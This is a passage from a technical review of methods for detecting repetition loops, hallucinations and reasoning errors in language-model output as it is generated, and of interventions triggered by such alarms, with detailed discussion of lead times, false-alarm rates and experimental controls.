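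The probes gave early warnings mainly on the two models whose loops start late. On Mistral, where half of the loops start by about token 410, the length of the output so far is a weak predictor of a loop, and the probe mostly failed to warn. This is what one would expect if the probes relied partly on length, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

The rise in flags before the onset doesn't rule this out. Tokens close to the onset also come later in the response, and De Negri and colleagues found that every probe flagged more tokens in sound responses as they grew longer. On Llama, flags in long sound responses eventually reached the level that the adapted probes showed far ahead of a loop.

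The Apertus results give some evidence that the adapted probes detect something besides length. More than 1,000 tokens before a loop, they already flagged a larger share of the text than they did at any of the first 2,048 positions in sound responses. Length alone would not produce that difference, but a difficult or repetitive task might.

A useful control would be a rule that raises an alarm at a fixed token number well before the limit. An alarm at token 700, for example, would come before more than half of Apertus's loops. Whether it could stay within a 5% budget depends on how many sound responses run past 700 tokens. De Negri and colleagues' length rule applies only at the limit, so it shows that length can classify finished responses but not how well length could warn of a loop. Another control would compare looping and sound responses to the same prompt at the same token position,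 which would remove the effects of length and task.

### On unfamiliar tasks

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources, competitive programming and medical questions, out of training and calibration. The ordinary probes still caught at least 96% of the loops on these tasks, but their early-warning rate fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral, where random alarms had a rate of 20%. The median first alarm came after the onset on all three models.

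The threshold may explain part of the drop. The ordinary probes raised false alarms on about 0.3% of the sound responses from the new sources, far below the 5% budget. A lower threshold for these tasks would presumably have produced earlier alarms. On the familiar tasks, Llama's early-warning rate fell by a similar amount when the researchers tightened the budget to 1%.

Earlier loops may also explain some of the drop in warning. On the new tasks, Llama's loops started at a median of around token 330 instead of 1,140. But Mistral's probe also gave less warning, even though its loops started somewhat later than before, so earlier loops can't be the whole explanation.

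The adapted probes did better in some cases, but not reliably. The best one for Apertus raised an alarm before all 24 loops, typically 632 tokens ahead. For Llama, the adapted probe warned before 95% of the loops it caught in programming tasks but only 2% of those it caught in medical tasks. The best adapted probe for Mistral averaged 73% across three training runs, but the runs differed so widely that the average is a poor guide to how a new run would perform.

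### Longer leads, more false alarms

Duan and colleagues report much earlier warnings on eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. They tested the models on LoopBench, 700 long calculations and logic puzzles that they designed to provoke loops. LoopBench separates numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Their monitor covers only statement loops, because a correct calculation can also contain repeated digits.

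For each sentence $i$, a linear classifier turns the average hidden state into a score $x_i$. Duan and colleagues trained it to distinguish repetitive text from normal reasoning. The monitor then keeps a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal responses. The total grows when scores are above that average and shrinks when they are below it. If $r$ is 0.2 and four sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the total goes from 0 to 0.7, 1.2 and 1.8. The monitor raises an alarm only if the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model, so one odd sentence is not enough.

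This monitor raised an alarm before onset in 64% to 76% of loops, with an average lead of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, it caught more loops early, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

Duan and colleagues' lead times are not directly comparable with De Negri and colleagues' medians, because they are averaged only over loops caught before onset. For example, if one alarm comes 2,000 tokens before onset and two others come 100 and 300 tokens after it, the average lead over early alarms is 2,000 tokens, but the median over all three alarms is 100 tokens late.

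A looser threshold also lengthens the lead. On Apertus, the ordinary probe's median first alarm moved from 38 tokens after the onset with a 1% budget to 253 tokens before it with a 10% budget. Some of the long leads may be accidental. If about 30% of normal responses trigger an alarm, a similar share of looping responses might do so for reasons unrelated to the loop, and in a long trace such an alarm could come thousands of tokens early. Duan and colleagues don't compare their results with random alarms, so it is unclear how large this effect is.

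They also measure lead time from the start of exact repetition, which a rule identifies. If a model first repeats its reasoning in different words, an alarm during that stretch counts as early warning, even though it would be detecting circular reasoning that had already begun. Such an alarm would still be useful, since the response could run for another thousand tokens or more before the text repeats exactly.

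The false-alarm rate needs an explanation. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total in a held-out set of normal responses, so none of those responses could have raised an alarm. Yet about a quarter to a third of the normal test responses did. Either the two sets of responses differed considerably, or the calibration involved something the paper doesn't describe.

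The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal responses, so the results don't directly show how many false alarms the monitor would raise where loops are rare. For the distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the monitor caught 76% of loops early and raised false alarms in 28% of normal responses. If only 32 in 1,000 responses looped, as on Apertus, those rates would give about 24 early warnings and 271 false alarms.

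## How quickly can a monitor react once a hallucination has begun?

A monitor has much less time to catch a hallucination than a repetition loop, because a false date, for example, can be complete within a few tokens. In the most direct test of reaction time so far, the average delay was between 11 and 31 tokens, depending on the detector. These averages include only the minority of hallucinations that the detectors caught.

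### Where a hallucinated span begins

The test uses *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. The models answered questions, summarised news or described businesses using source material in the prompt. Annotators marked every stretch of text, or span, that contradicted the source or went beyond it, so even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it.

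The onset is the first token of the first marked span. In one example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the response says "between 20 and 32 weeks". The marked span starts at "between", one word before the wrong number. *Enoki* (2026) reports that annotators often mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the error alone. Two annotators labelled each response, and their agreement was 91.8% for whole responses but 78.8% for spans. A difference of one or two tokens in delay therefore means little.

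### A change at an unknown moment

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the onset as a change point, an unknown moment when the distribution of the observations changes. The monitor checks the observations one at a time and must raise an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms before it.

Reacting quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the detection rule raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would make it react sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

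Itkin measures both sides of this conflict. If $\theta$ is the onset and $\tau$ is the token at which the alarm comes, the two measures are

$$\text{ARL}_0 = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau], \qquad \text{EDD} = \mathbb{E}_\theta[(\tau - \theta)^+]$$

The average run length to false alarm is the average number of tokens the rule reads before it raises an alarm in text with no hallucination. The expected detection delay is the average number of tokens from the onset to the alarm. The plus sign turns negative values into zero.

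### Adding up the evidence

The classical rule for this problem is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_t = \max(S_{t-1} + \ell_t,\; 0), \qquad \ell_t = \ln p_1(X_t) - \ln p_0(X_t)$$

$X_t$ stands for the features measured at token $t$, such as the token's probability. The log-likelihood ratio $\ell_t$ compares how likely those features are in hallucinated text ($p_1$) and in faithful text ($p_0$), and is positive when they are more typical of hallucinated text. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total $S_t$ reaches a threshold. Duan and colleagues use a running total of the same form for repetition loops.

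Here are six invented tokens, with a hallucination that begins at token 4 and a threshold of 3:

| Token | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.7: alarm |

The delay is two tokens. No single token reaches the threshold, so checking each one separately would miss the change. Without the floor at zero, the evidence from the first three tokens would hold the total down to 2.0 at token 6, and there would be no alarm.

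### How fast could any rule be?

Gary Lorden published a lower limit on the delay in 1971. For any rule whose average run length to false alarm is at least $\gamma$,

$$\text{EDD} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)}\,(1 + o(1))$$

Here $D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio of a hallucinated token, which measures how much evidence each new token supplies. The last factor approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. Itkin estimates $D$ at 3.5 nats and sets $\gamma$ to 100, or one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens. The limit is then ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

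This calculation assumes that each token adds new evidence. Several of Itkin's features are running averages, so neighbouring tokens partly repeat the same evidence and the true limit is probably higher. The calculation also assumes that the text stays hallucinated after the change, but hallucinated spans last about 11 tokens on average. The formula is exact only when false alarms are extremely rare, and one per 100 tokens is too frequent for that. The value of 3.5 nats depends on Itkin's estimation method. A second method gave 2.8 nats and a limit of 1.6 tokens, so the limit is best stated as one or two tokens.

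### What the detectors achieved

Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 responses, of which 943 contained a hallucination. The detectors used 33 features per token, taken from the text, from a model that checks each sentence against the source, and from token probabilities. Two of them scored each token separately, one with a linear formula and one with decision trees. A recurrent network instead carried a summary of the earlier tokens forward, and Itkin ran it with and without an explicit CUSUM. These are the results at one false alarm per 100 tokens:

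| Detector | Average delay on caught onsets | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Itkin's summary states that every detector catches under a third of onsets, although the decision trees caught 40%. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the response, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

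The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets, so it may be fast partly because it catches only the easy ones. Most of its advantage over the linear detector comes from scoring individual tokens better. Replacing the linear formula with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up evidence across tokens cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's use of earlier context cut it by 1.9 more, which could be due to chance.

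A delay of 11 tokens is more than twice the length of a typical hallucination. Itkin's companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), reports a median span of five tokens. Many of the alarms therefore probably came after the first false passage had ended.

As with loops, it helps to compare the detectors with random alarms. Itkin doesn't report this comparison, but his figures allow a rough estimate. One detector missed 98% of onsets and had an average delay of 80.6 tokens with misses included, so about 80 tokens typically remain after an onset. The test responses average about 126 tokens, which puts a typical onset near token 46. At one random alarm per 100 tokens, the first alarm would come after the onset in about 35% of such responses, with an average delay of about 35 tokens. The linear detector is hardly better, with its first alarm after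 the onset in 31% of responses and an average delay of 30.8 tokens, but the other detectors react faster than random alarms would.

The delays could be even longer in live use. The 33 features include each token's relative position in the response, which is unknown until the response ends, and a score for the whole sentence, which depends on words after the token. Unless Itkin recalculated these features for partial text, the detectors had information that a live monitor would lack.

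### Why the gap to the limit is so large

The best delay, 11.5 tokens, is about nine times the theoretical limit. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which extracts only 0.78 nats of usable evidence per token from the 3.5 in the features. Using 0.78 in the formula gives a predicted delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because the scores of neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, which the formula doesn't account for.

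Much of the unused evidence is in how widely the features vary, which these detectors handle badly. Suppose a feature stays near 0 in faithful text but jumps between −2 and 2 in hallucinated text. Its average is 0 in both, so adding up its values would not reveal the change, but its wider spread would. Itkin found that differences in the averages of the raw features provide only 0.40 nats, and that faithful and hallucinated text differ more in spread.

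Rescaling the score didn't change the delay. Adding a feature based on five fresh samples of each response didn't help either, even though it contained new information. Itkin suggests hidden states as a better source.

### One false alarm per hundred tokens

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds strict, but here it applies to each token. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a faithful response of 120 tokens is

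$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$$

A monitor that stopped a response at the first alarm would cut off about 70% of sound responses. The share would be lower if the alarms clustered in a few responses, but probably still far too high for a chat service.

To interrupt only 1% of these responses, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 12,000 tokens. Even the 5% limit that De Negri and colleagues used for loops would allow only one per 2,300 tokens at this length. Lorden's limit rises slowly, from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens, when $\gamma$ goes from 100 to 12,000. But Lorden's limit assumes that evidence keeps arriving until the rule raises an alarm. With a much higher threshold, many short hallucinations would end before enough evidence had accumulated to reach it. Itkin's strictest test allowed one false alarm per 200 tokens, so it doesn't show how many onsets the detectors would catch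 at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

### No credit for early warning

In Itkin's experiment, an alarm before the onset counts as a miss and receives the maximum delay. An alarm three tokens before a false date therefore scores the same as no alarm, even though it might be the most useful alarm a monitor could give.

Alarms raised before the onset seem to account for many of the misses. When Itkin made the threshold stricter, from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 200, the share of onsets caught by the recurrent detector with CUSUM rose from 19% to 32%. A higher threshold can't create an alarm in a response that had none, so the extra catches must come from responses in which the lower threshold had triggered one too early.

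Some of those early alarms might have been real warnings, but the change-point model treats them all as accidents because it assumes that the features follow the same distribution in all text before the onset. If the assumption is true, no rule can give early warning from these features. If it is false, the scoring penalises a detector for responding to a change before the onset. Researchers could test the assumption by measuring whether alarms become more frequent as the onset approaches, as De Negri and colleagues did for loops. They would first have to remove the whole-sentence scores, which can change before the onset just because they include the false words that follow.

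### The first token stands out

The change-point model also assumes that the evidence stays equally strong after the onset. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured the uncertainty of four Llama-2 and Mistral models on the RAGTruth responses and found that this evidence weakened after the first hallucinated token. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated span from faithful tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the span was only slightly above 0.5. This fits the brief jump in uncertainty that Chakrabarti found at unsupported claims.

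Waiting therefore does little to help a monitor that relies on entropy. For a brief signal like this, a rule that tests each token separately may work better than CUSUM. Xie and colleagues describe such a rule, the Shewhart chart, which maximises the chance of an alarm at the moment of the change.

As at any fork, a monitor can read this entropy just before the software picks the token, but can't tell from it whether the chosen word will be false. The signal also varied greatly between responses.

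In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to mark the first token and the later tokens of each hallucinated span in answers from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their main classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 for first tokens and 0.74 for later ones. Yet it found only 23% of the first tokens, and 46% of its onset flags were wrong. First tokens made up 2.4% of the text, so even a small error rate on ordinary tokens produces many false alarms. The classifier also reads the text in both directions, so it can't run while the model is writing.

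### Probes that flag invented names

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that run during generation to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. To label the training data, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for evidence of each entity in long factual answers. In a test with planted errors, this labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

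On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and an adapted probe reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for token entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, the adapted probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

The unit matters here as much as it did in Itkin's test. If an answer contains 20 correct entities and false alarms are independent, a 10% false-alarm rate per entity gives an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. The measured rate also excludes alarms on words outside any entity.

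These scores don't show how quickly the probes react. Each entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens, so an alarm on the first token counts the same as one on the last. In "born in 2002", the only wrong token may be the final "02", and training encourages the probe to concentrate on the most informative token. For a short entity, the delay can be only a few tokens. The probes also can't reliably flag a false relationship between two real entities, because neither name is invented.

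The warning signs don't seem to be specific to the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on another model's answers, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Gupta and Buscaldi likewise detected onsets in Mistral-7B's text about as well from the hidden states of the smaller SmolLM2 as from Mistral's own, though their test had only 57 onsets. Much of the signal may therefore come from the text itself, which any capable model can process.

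A later paper, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), uses two probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT. One finds where each entity begins and ends, and the other evaluates the complete entity. Splitting the task made detection more reliable but slower, because the second probe can't evaluate an entity until the model has finished writing it.

*DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on Qwen2.5-7B's partial answers to exam questions. Its AUROC was only 4.9 points higher on the full answer than on the first 5%. Most of the signal was available almost from the start, which suggests that the detector relied largely on the question rather than on a particular false statement.

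Reaction time is still not a standard measure. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) rates its detector mainly by precision, recall and F1 over individual tokens. These measures give the same score to a detector that flags only the first five tokens of a ten-token hallucination and one that flags only the last five.

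## Does acting on an alarm prevent the failure?

An alarm prevents a failure only if the response to it works. Researchers have tried five kinds of response:

| Response | What the software does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the text, or makes the model answer at once | Doesn't correct anything |
| Return and resample | Deletes text back to an earlier prefix and continues from there | Fails if the earlier prefix is already hopeless |
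| Branch briefly | Writes several short continuations and keeps one | Needs a way to pick the right one |
| Change the prompt | Adds an instruction or a hint of doubt | Can leave the faulty text in view |
| Alter hidden states | Adds a vector to the hidden states as the model writes | Needs a vector that helps |

Some responses to an alarm raise accuracy or save tokens, but it is much less clear that they work because the alarm came at the right moment.

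### How far back should the model go?

Sampling a new continuation from the point of the alarm doesn't improve the odds, because the continuation value there already averages over everything the model might write next. If $a$ is the step where the alarm comes and $r$ is the step the model returns to, one new attempt changes the chance of a correct answer by

$$V_r - V_a$$

Suppose an alarm comes after the sign error in step 6 of the triangle solution, when the estimated value is zero. The table uses the invented rollout results for that solution, assuming that every attempt runs to step 10. The last column is the number of steps to rewrite divided by the chance of success.

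| Return to the end of | Chance of a correct answer | Steps to rewrite | Steps written per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 (start again) | 0.75 | 10 | 13 |
| Step 3 | 0.69 | 7 | 10 |
| Step 5 | 0.06 | 5 | 80 |
| Step 6 | 0 | 4 | No correct answers |

A monitor that treated the first invalid step as the onset would return to the end of step 5. The solution already follows the area plan by then, so nearly every retry would fail. Treating the unrecoverable step as the onset means returning to the end of step 3, which takes two more steps per attempt but succeeds 11 times as often. Starting over succeeds slightly more often still, but discards three sound steps.

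An early warning at the end of step 3 helps only if the software also changes something, such as the prompt, or compares several continuations. Otherwise, the chance of success is 0.69 whether the model carries on or writes step 4 afresh. A false alarm can do harm. If a sound solution has reached a 0.95 chance of success, sending it back to the end of step 3 lowers that chance by 26 percentage points.

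These values come from rollouts scored against an answer key, which a monitor in live use doesn't have. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested an estimate that takes less compute and needs no key. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to predict what share of continuations would end in each possible answer. A sudden change in those shares could mark a point for the model to return to. On ten algebra questions, the average mismatch between predicted and actual shares was 0.11 (zero is perfect), compared with 0.19 for probes that used another model's hidden states for the same text. But the test held out individual tokens rather than whole questions, so a probe could do well because it had seen neighbouring tokens during training.

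The same study suggests that editing hidden states must also start early enough to work. To steer the model towards an answer, Zur and colleagues took the average hidden state of 500 responses that gave this answer, subtracted the average of 500 that didn't, and added the difference at every token from a chosen point on. In one question about a book sale, the correct answer was a 3% profit, but the model wrote "loss" at token 114 and then answered a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly often when it began before that token and almost never when it began after. Steering also tended to work better where unsteered continuations were more likely to reach that answer (a correlation of 0.57). The tests covered only four questions, and the method requires knowing the right answer in advance.

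### Branching when uncertainty rises

GUARD, the method that Zhu and colleagues built on their analysis of failure onsets, branches at the current position instead of going back. It checks the first token of each new segment and intervenes if the entropy there is unusually high for that response:

$$\mathcal{H}(x_t) > Q_{0.9}(\mathcal{H}_{<t})$$

$Q_{0.9}$ is the level that 90% of the earlier entropies fall below. The model then writes three continuations of up to 200 tokens. One continues normally, and the others open with "Wait," and "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. It stops branching in the last fifth of the 10,000-token budget. If the model is then about to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning so that the model has to answer.

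GUARD adapts its threshold to each response, so it will also intervene in sound ones. It picks the continuation with the lowest entropy, which favours the one the model is most confident in, and that continuation may be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested GUARD on two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and on QwQ-32B. Each cell gives accuracy in percent without and with GUARD, followed by the average number of tokens in thousands:

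| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 → 33.3 (8.9 → 9.4) | 33.3 → 60.0 (8.4 → 8.5) | 53.3 → 76.7 (8.7 → 9.2) |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 → 26.7 (8.3 → 8.5) | 26.7 → 36.7 (8.0 → 9.2) | 36.7 → 53.3 (8.7 → 9.4) |
| AMC 2023 | 57.0 → 72.5 (5.8 → 6.5) | 82.5 → 87.5 (4.7 → 5.8) | 77.5 → 92.5 (6.3 → 7.2) |
| MATH-500 | 78.9 → 81.2 (3.8 → 4.8) | 87.5 → 90.6 (3.4 → 4.1) | 92.4 → 93.0 (4.0 → 4.9) |
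| Minerva (science) | 29.5 → 34.6 (5.2 → 6.4) | 39.7 → 41.9 (4.5 → 5.3) | 46.0 → 50.4 (5.2 → 6.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.8 → 20.7 (6.9 → 7.7) | 43.5 → 50.0 (6.0 → 6.6) | 73.8 → 80.0 (6.6 → 6.5) |
| OlympiadBench | 39.1 → 43.7 (6.3 → 7.6) | 52.6 → 55.9 (6.0 → 6.8) | 58.8 → 69.8 (6.8 → 8.9) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.8 → 47.0 (7.3 → 7.6) | 44.4 → 56.6 (6.6 → 7.4) | 56.1 → 54.5 (6.7 → 7.5) |
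| Average | 36.2 → 45.0 (6.6 → 7.3) | 51.3 → 59.8 (6.0 → 6.7) | 61.8 → 71.3 (6.6 → 7.5) |

The average gain is 8.5 to 9.5 points, with 11% to 14% more tokens. The largest gains come from small tests. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the rise from 33.3% to 60% is eight more correct answers. Token use may also be higher than the table shows, because GUARD's running budget counts only the branch it keeps. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.6% to 26.7%.

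Zhu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of GUARD on the 7B model:

| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51.3% | 6.0 |
| Full GUARD | 59.8% | 6.7 |
| No control of late reasoning | 53.0% | 7.9 |
| Fewer interventions (95th percentile) | 54.8% | 6.0 |
| More interventions (85th percentile) | 58.0% | 7.7 |
| s1, an earlier method that adds "Wait" without an entropy trigger | 53.3% | 6.8 |

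Without the late control, only 1.7 of the 8.5 points remain, although the model still branches at high entropy. Much of GUARD's benefit may therefore come from making the model finish within its budget. The branching and the late control could also depend on each other, and there is no result for late control alone.

The comparison with s1 comes closest to separating the effect of timing from that of extra computation. s1 uses about as many tokens as GUARD and scores 6.5 points lower, but it also lacks the choice between branches and the late control. A cleaner test would open the same three branches at randomly chosen segment boundaries, but Zhu and colleagues didn't run one. The settings they adopted were also the best of those they tried on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the full version's score a little.

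In one of GUARD's worked examples, returning to an earlier step would only have made the model repeat a correct calculation. The 7B model had to find the wavelength of light from a hydrogen atom dropping from energy level 100 to level 99. It correctly got 4.49 cm, but then decided this was impossibly long and looked for a mistake until it ran out of tokens. With GUARD, the branch that opened with "Wait," checked the order of magnitude and kept the answer.

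### Cutting off a loop

Stopping late is more clearly useful for repetition. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear classifier to recognise repetitive passages from the hidden state at each blank line. When the classifier flags two passages in a row, or five if they are very short, the software deletes the latest one and adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." The model then continues with a new token limit, usually 4,000.

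This method detects a loop only after the text has started repeating. It then goes back only one passage, so whatever mistake led to the loop stays in the text.

When the software only cut responses, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.6 fell from 90% to 78% on school mathematics and from 91% to 83% on MATH-500. Adding the sentence and the fresh budget brought both back to about 90%. So some of the cut responses would have reached the right answer if left to continue, or could still reach it with a little more text.

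The benefit is shorter responses. When the software always picked the most likely token, which makes loops common, responses to GPQA-Diamond became 39% to 57% shorter on three distilled models. Accuracy stayed the same for one model and fell by 1.0 and 2.5 points for the others. At a temperature of 0.6, responses were 1% to 27% shorter across four benchmarks. Some responses looped again after the restart, but the limit on length then kept the wasted text short.

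Xie and colleagues also tried penalties that discourage repetition throughout a response, without waiting for an alarm. A penalty on frequent tokens cut the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%. A milder penalty on any token already used lowered it by only one percentage point and raised accuracy on two other benchmarks. An alarm therefore isn't always necessary, but acting only on flagged text avoids the risk of disrupting every response.

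### Does a failed edit make the signal useless?

Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted wrong answers from hidden states, and they tried to use the same signal to correct those answers. The table shows accuracy before and after each intervention, unless otherwise noted.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the error direction, strongest setting | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
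| Let the probe pick from 12 samples | 62% (random pick 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random pick 72%, majority vote 75%) |
| Ask the model to revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Ask it to revise only the wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replace hidden states with those from a correct trace | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Mix the two sets of hidden states equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

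Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. Their results show that these edits don't repair reasoning, but an alarm based on the signal could still help determine when to use a different intervention.

Steering is the most direct test of whether the signal has a causal role. It changes each hidden state $h$ to

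$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the direction that the probe associates with errors. At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the part of $h$ along that direction. At $\alpha = 8$, the strongest setting, it reverses that part and makes it seven times as large, which is no longer removal. Settings from 0.5 to 5 changed accuracy by between zero and three points. This is fair evidence that removing the probe's direction does little. But the direction that best predicts errors needn't be one that the model uses to produce them.

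Using the probe to pick from 12 samples tests whether it can distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem, which a probe that mostly detects difficult problems can't do. It doesn't test causes. At least one of the 12 samples was correct for 88% of problems on the 3B model and 91% on the 7B model, so a correct answer was usually available to pick.

Yuan and colleagues tested revision from the worst possible point, giving the model its finished trace, with the mistake and everything built on it, and asking it to improve the trace. Even when they triggered revision only for answers they knew to be wrong, it repaired about one in 40 on the 3B model and one in 30 on the 7B model. A perfect alarm was therefore almost useless when followed by this kind of revision. The experiment didn't test going back to an earlier prefix and sampling again.

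Mixing hidden states gives only weak evidence about what causes mistakes. A hidden state carries information about the particular words around it, so an average of the states from two different texts may not match any state the model has ever computed. If the output then gets much worse, the mixture was harmful, but this doesn't show whether the error signal contributes to mistakes. Swapping states completely did less damage than mixing them equally, which is consistent with the averaging itself causing harm.

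In one contrary result from the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All of that model's scores in the experiment are multiples of one fifteenth, so the test may have had only 15 problems, in which case the model went from five correct answers to seven.

Other internal signals do affect what models write. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a confidence vector at the end of a proposed answer changed how readily models backtracked, and did so more reliably than rewording the proposal to sound sure or unsure. *U-Space* (2026) reports that steering along certain directions makes a model uncertain. A monitor could trigger such edits. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes a system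 that steers hidden states for one reasoning step when entropy is high, and steers more strongly as entropy rises. But making a model backtrack more often helps only when the model is wrong.

### Adding doubt at the right step

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured both sides of that trade-off. Four open-weight models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solutions, located the first error in each failed trace. Theron then rewrote the stated confidence at that step and let the model continue.

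Writing 10% instead of 95% raised the share of errors that the models went on to correct by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The same edit on correct steps lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. If an edit gains $g$ points after a true alarm and loses $l$ points after a false one, it helps overall only when the share of alarms that are true exceeds

$$\frac{l}{g + l}$$

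That share is 50% with the largest gain and the largest loss. It is 86% with the smallest gain and the largest loss, though the two figures may come from different models.

Theron's alarm came from a judge with the answer key. The models' stated confidence could not have replaced the judge, because it averaged 95% or more at the step where they made their first error. The experiment therefore shows that intervening at the right step can work when an outside source identifies that step.

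Sourav and Balwani also started from known failures, in which Llama3-70B falsely claimed to have solved unsatisfiable logic problems. They gave the model the unsatisfiable problems again and told it to split each one into cases, follow the consequences of each case and look for contradictions. The model corrected 44 of its 52 false claims, and accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. As a control, they asked only for another careful attempt. The model then corrected six of the 52, and overall accuracy was 10.0%.

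The control makes it unlikely that a second attempt alone explains the improvement. But the successful prompt was also longer and more detailed, as Sourav and Balwani note, and it told the model that the problem "may be UNSAT", which was the right answer every time. A model that always answered "UNSAT" would have scored 100%, since the scoring checked the verdict and not the proof. The traces did contain more searching for contradictions (11% of sentences, up from 7%), so the model seems to have changed its method at least partly. Testing the same prompt on satisfiable problems would show how many correct answers it makes wrong.

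The researchers made this repair without an alarm. They used a solver to find the false claims and worked out the missing procedure from finished traces. Their warning score was close to chance on these failures before the answer appeared, so it could not have triggered the prompt in time.

### Is it the timing or the extra computation?

None of these experiments compares the same intervention made when the alarm sounds, at a random point, and after the error has become visible. All three versions would need the same total number of tokens, including discarded branches and deleted text. Otherwise, the version that samples the most would have an advantage unrelated to the alarm.

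The random points would also have to come as far into the response as the alarms do. If a monitor usually sounds around token 300 and the visible error comes around token 1,500, going back from the alarm lets the model rewrite more of the answer than going back from the error. An early alarm could therefore look valuable even if it sounded at the same token in every response.

In a hypothetical test, 50% of failing responses end correctly when the intervention follows the alarm, 48% when it comes at a matched random point, and 30% when it comes after the visible error. Acting early would then add 18 to 20 points, but the alarm's timing would account for at most two of them, so a timer could do nearly as well. If the random interventions scored 32% instead, most of the benefit would come from the alarm's timing. The test would also have to include responses that aren't failing, because a timer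 interrupts all of them and a good monitor interrupts only a few.

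## What would show that an internal signal reliably leads the visible error?

A timer can interrupt a response early too, so an alarm deserves credit for its timing only if the signal behind it changes before the error does. An accurate prediction of failure doesn't establish this. Researchers make four different claims about internal signals, often in similar words, and each claim needs its own evidence:

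| Claim about the signal | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It predicts a wrong answer | On new questions, failing responses score higher than sound ones |
| It rises before the onset | Labelled onsets, and scores that climb as the onset approaches |
| It rises before a reader could notice | A specified reader who sees the same text and notices later |
| It causes the failure | Changing only the signal changes how often the model fails |

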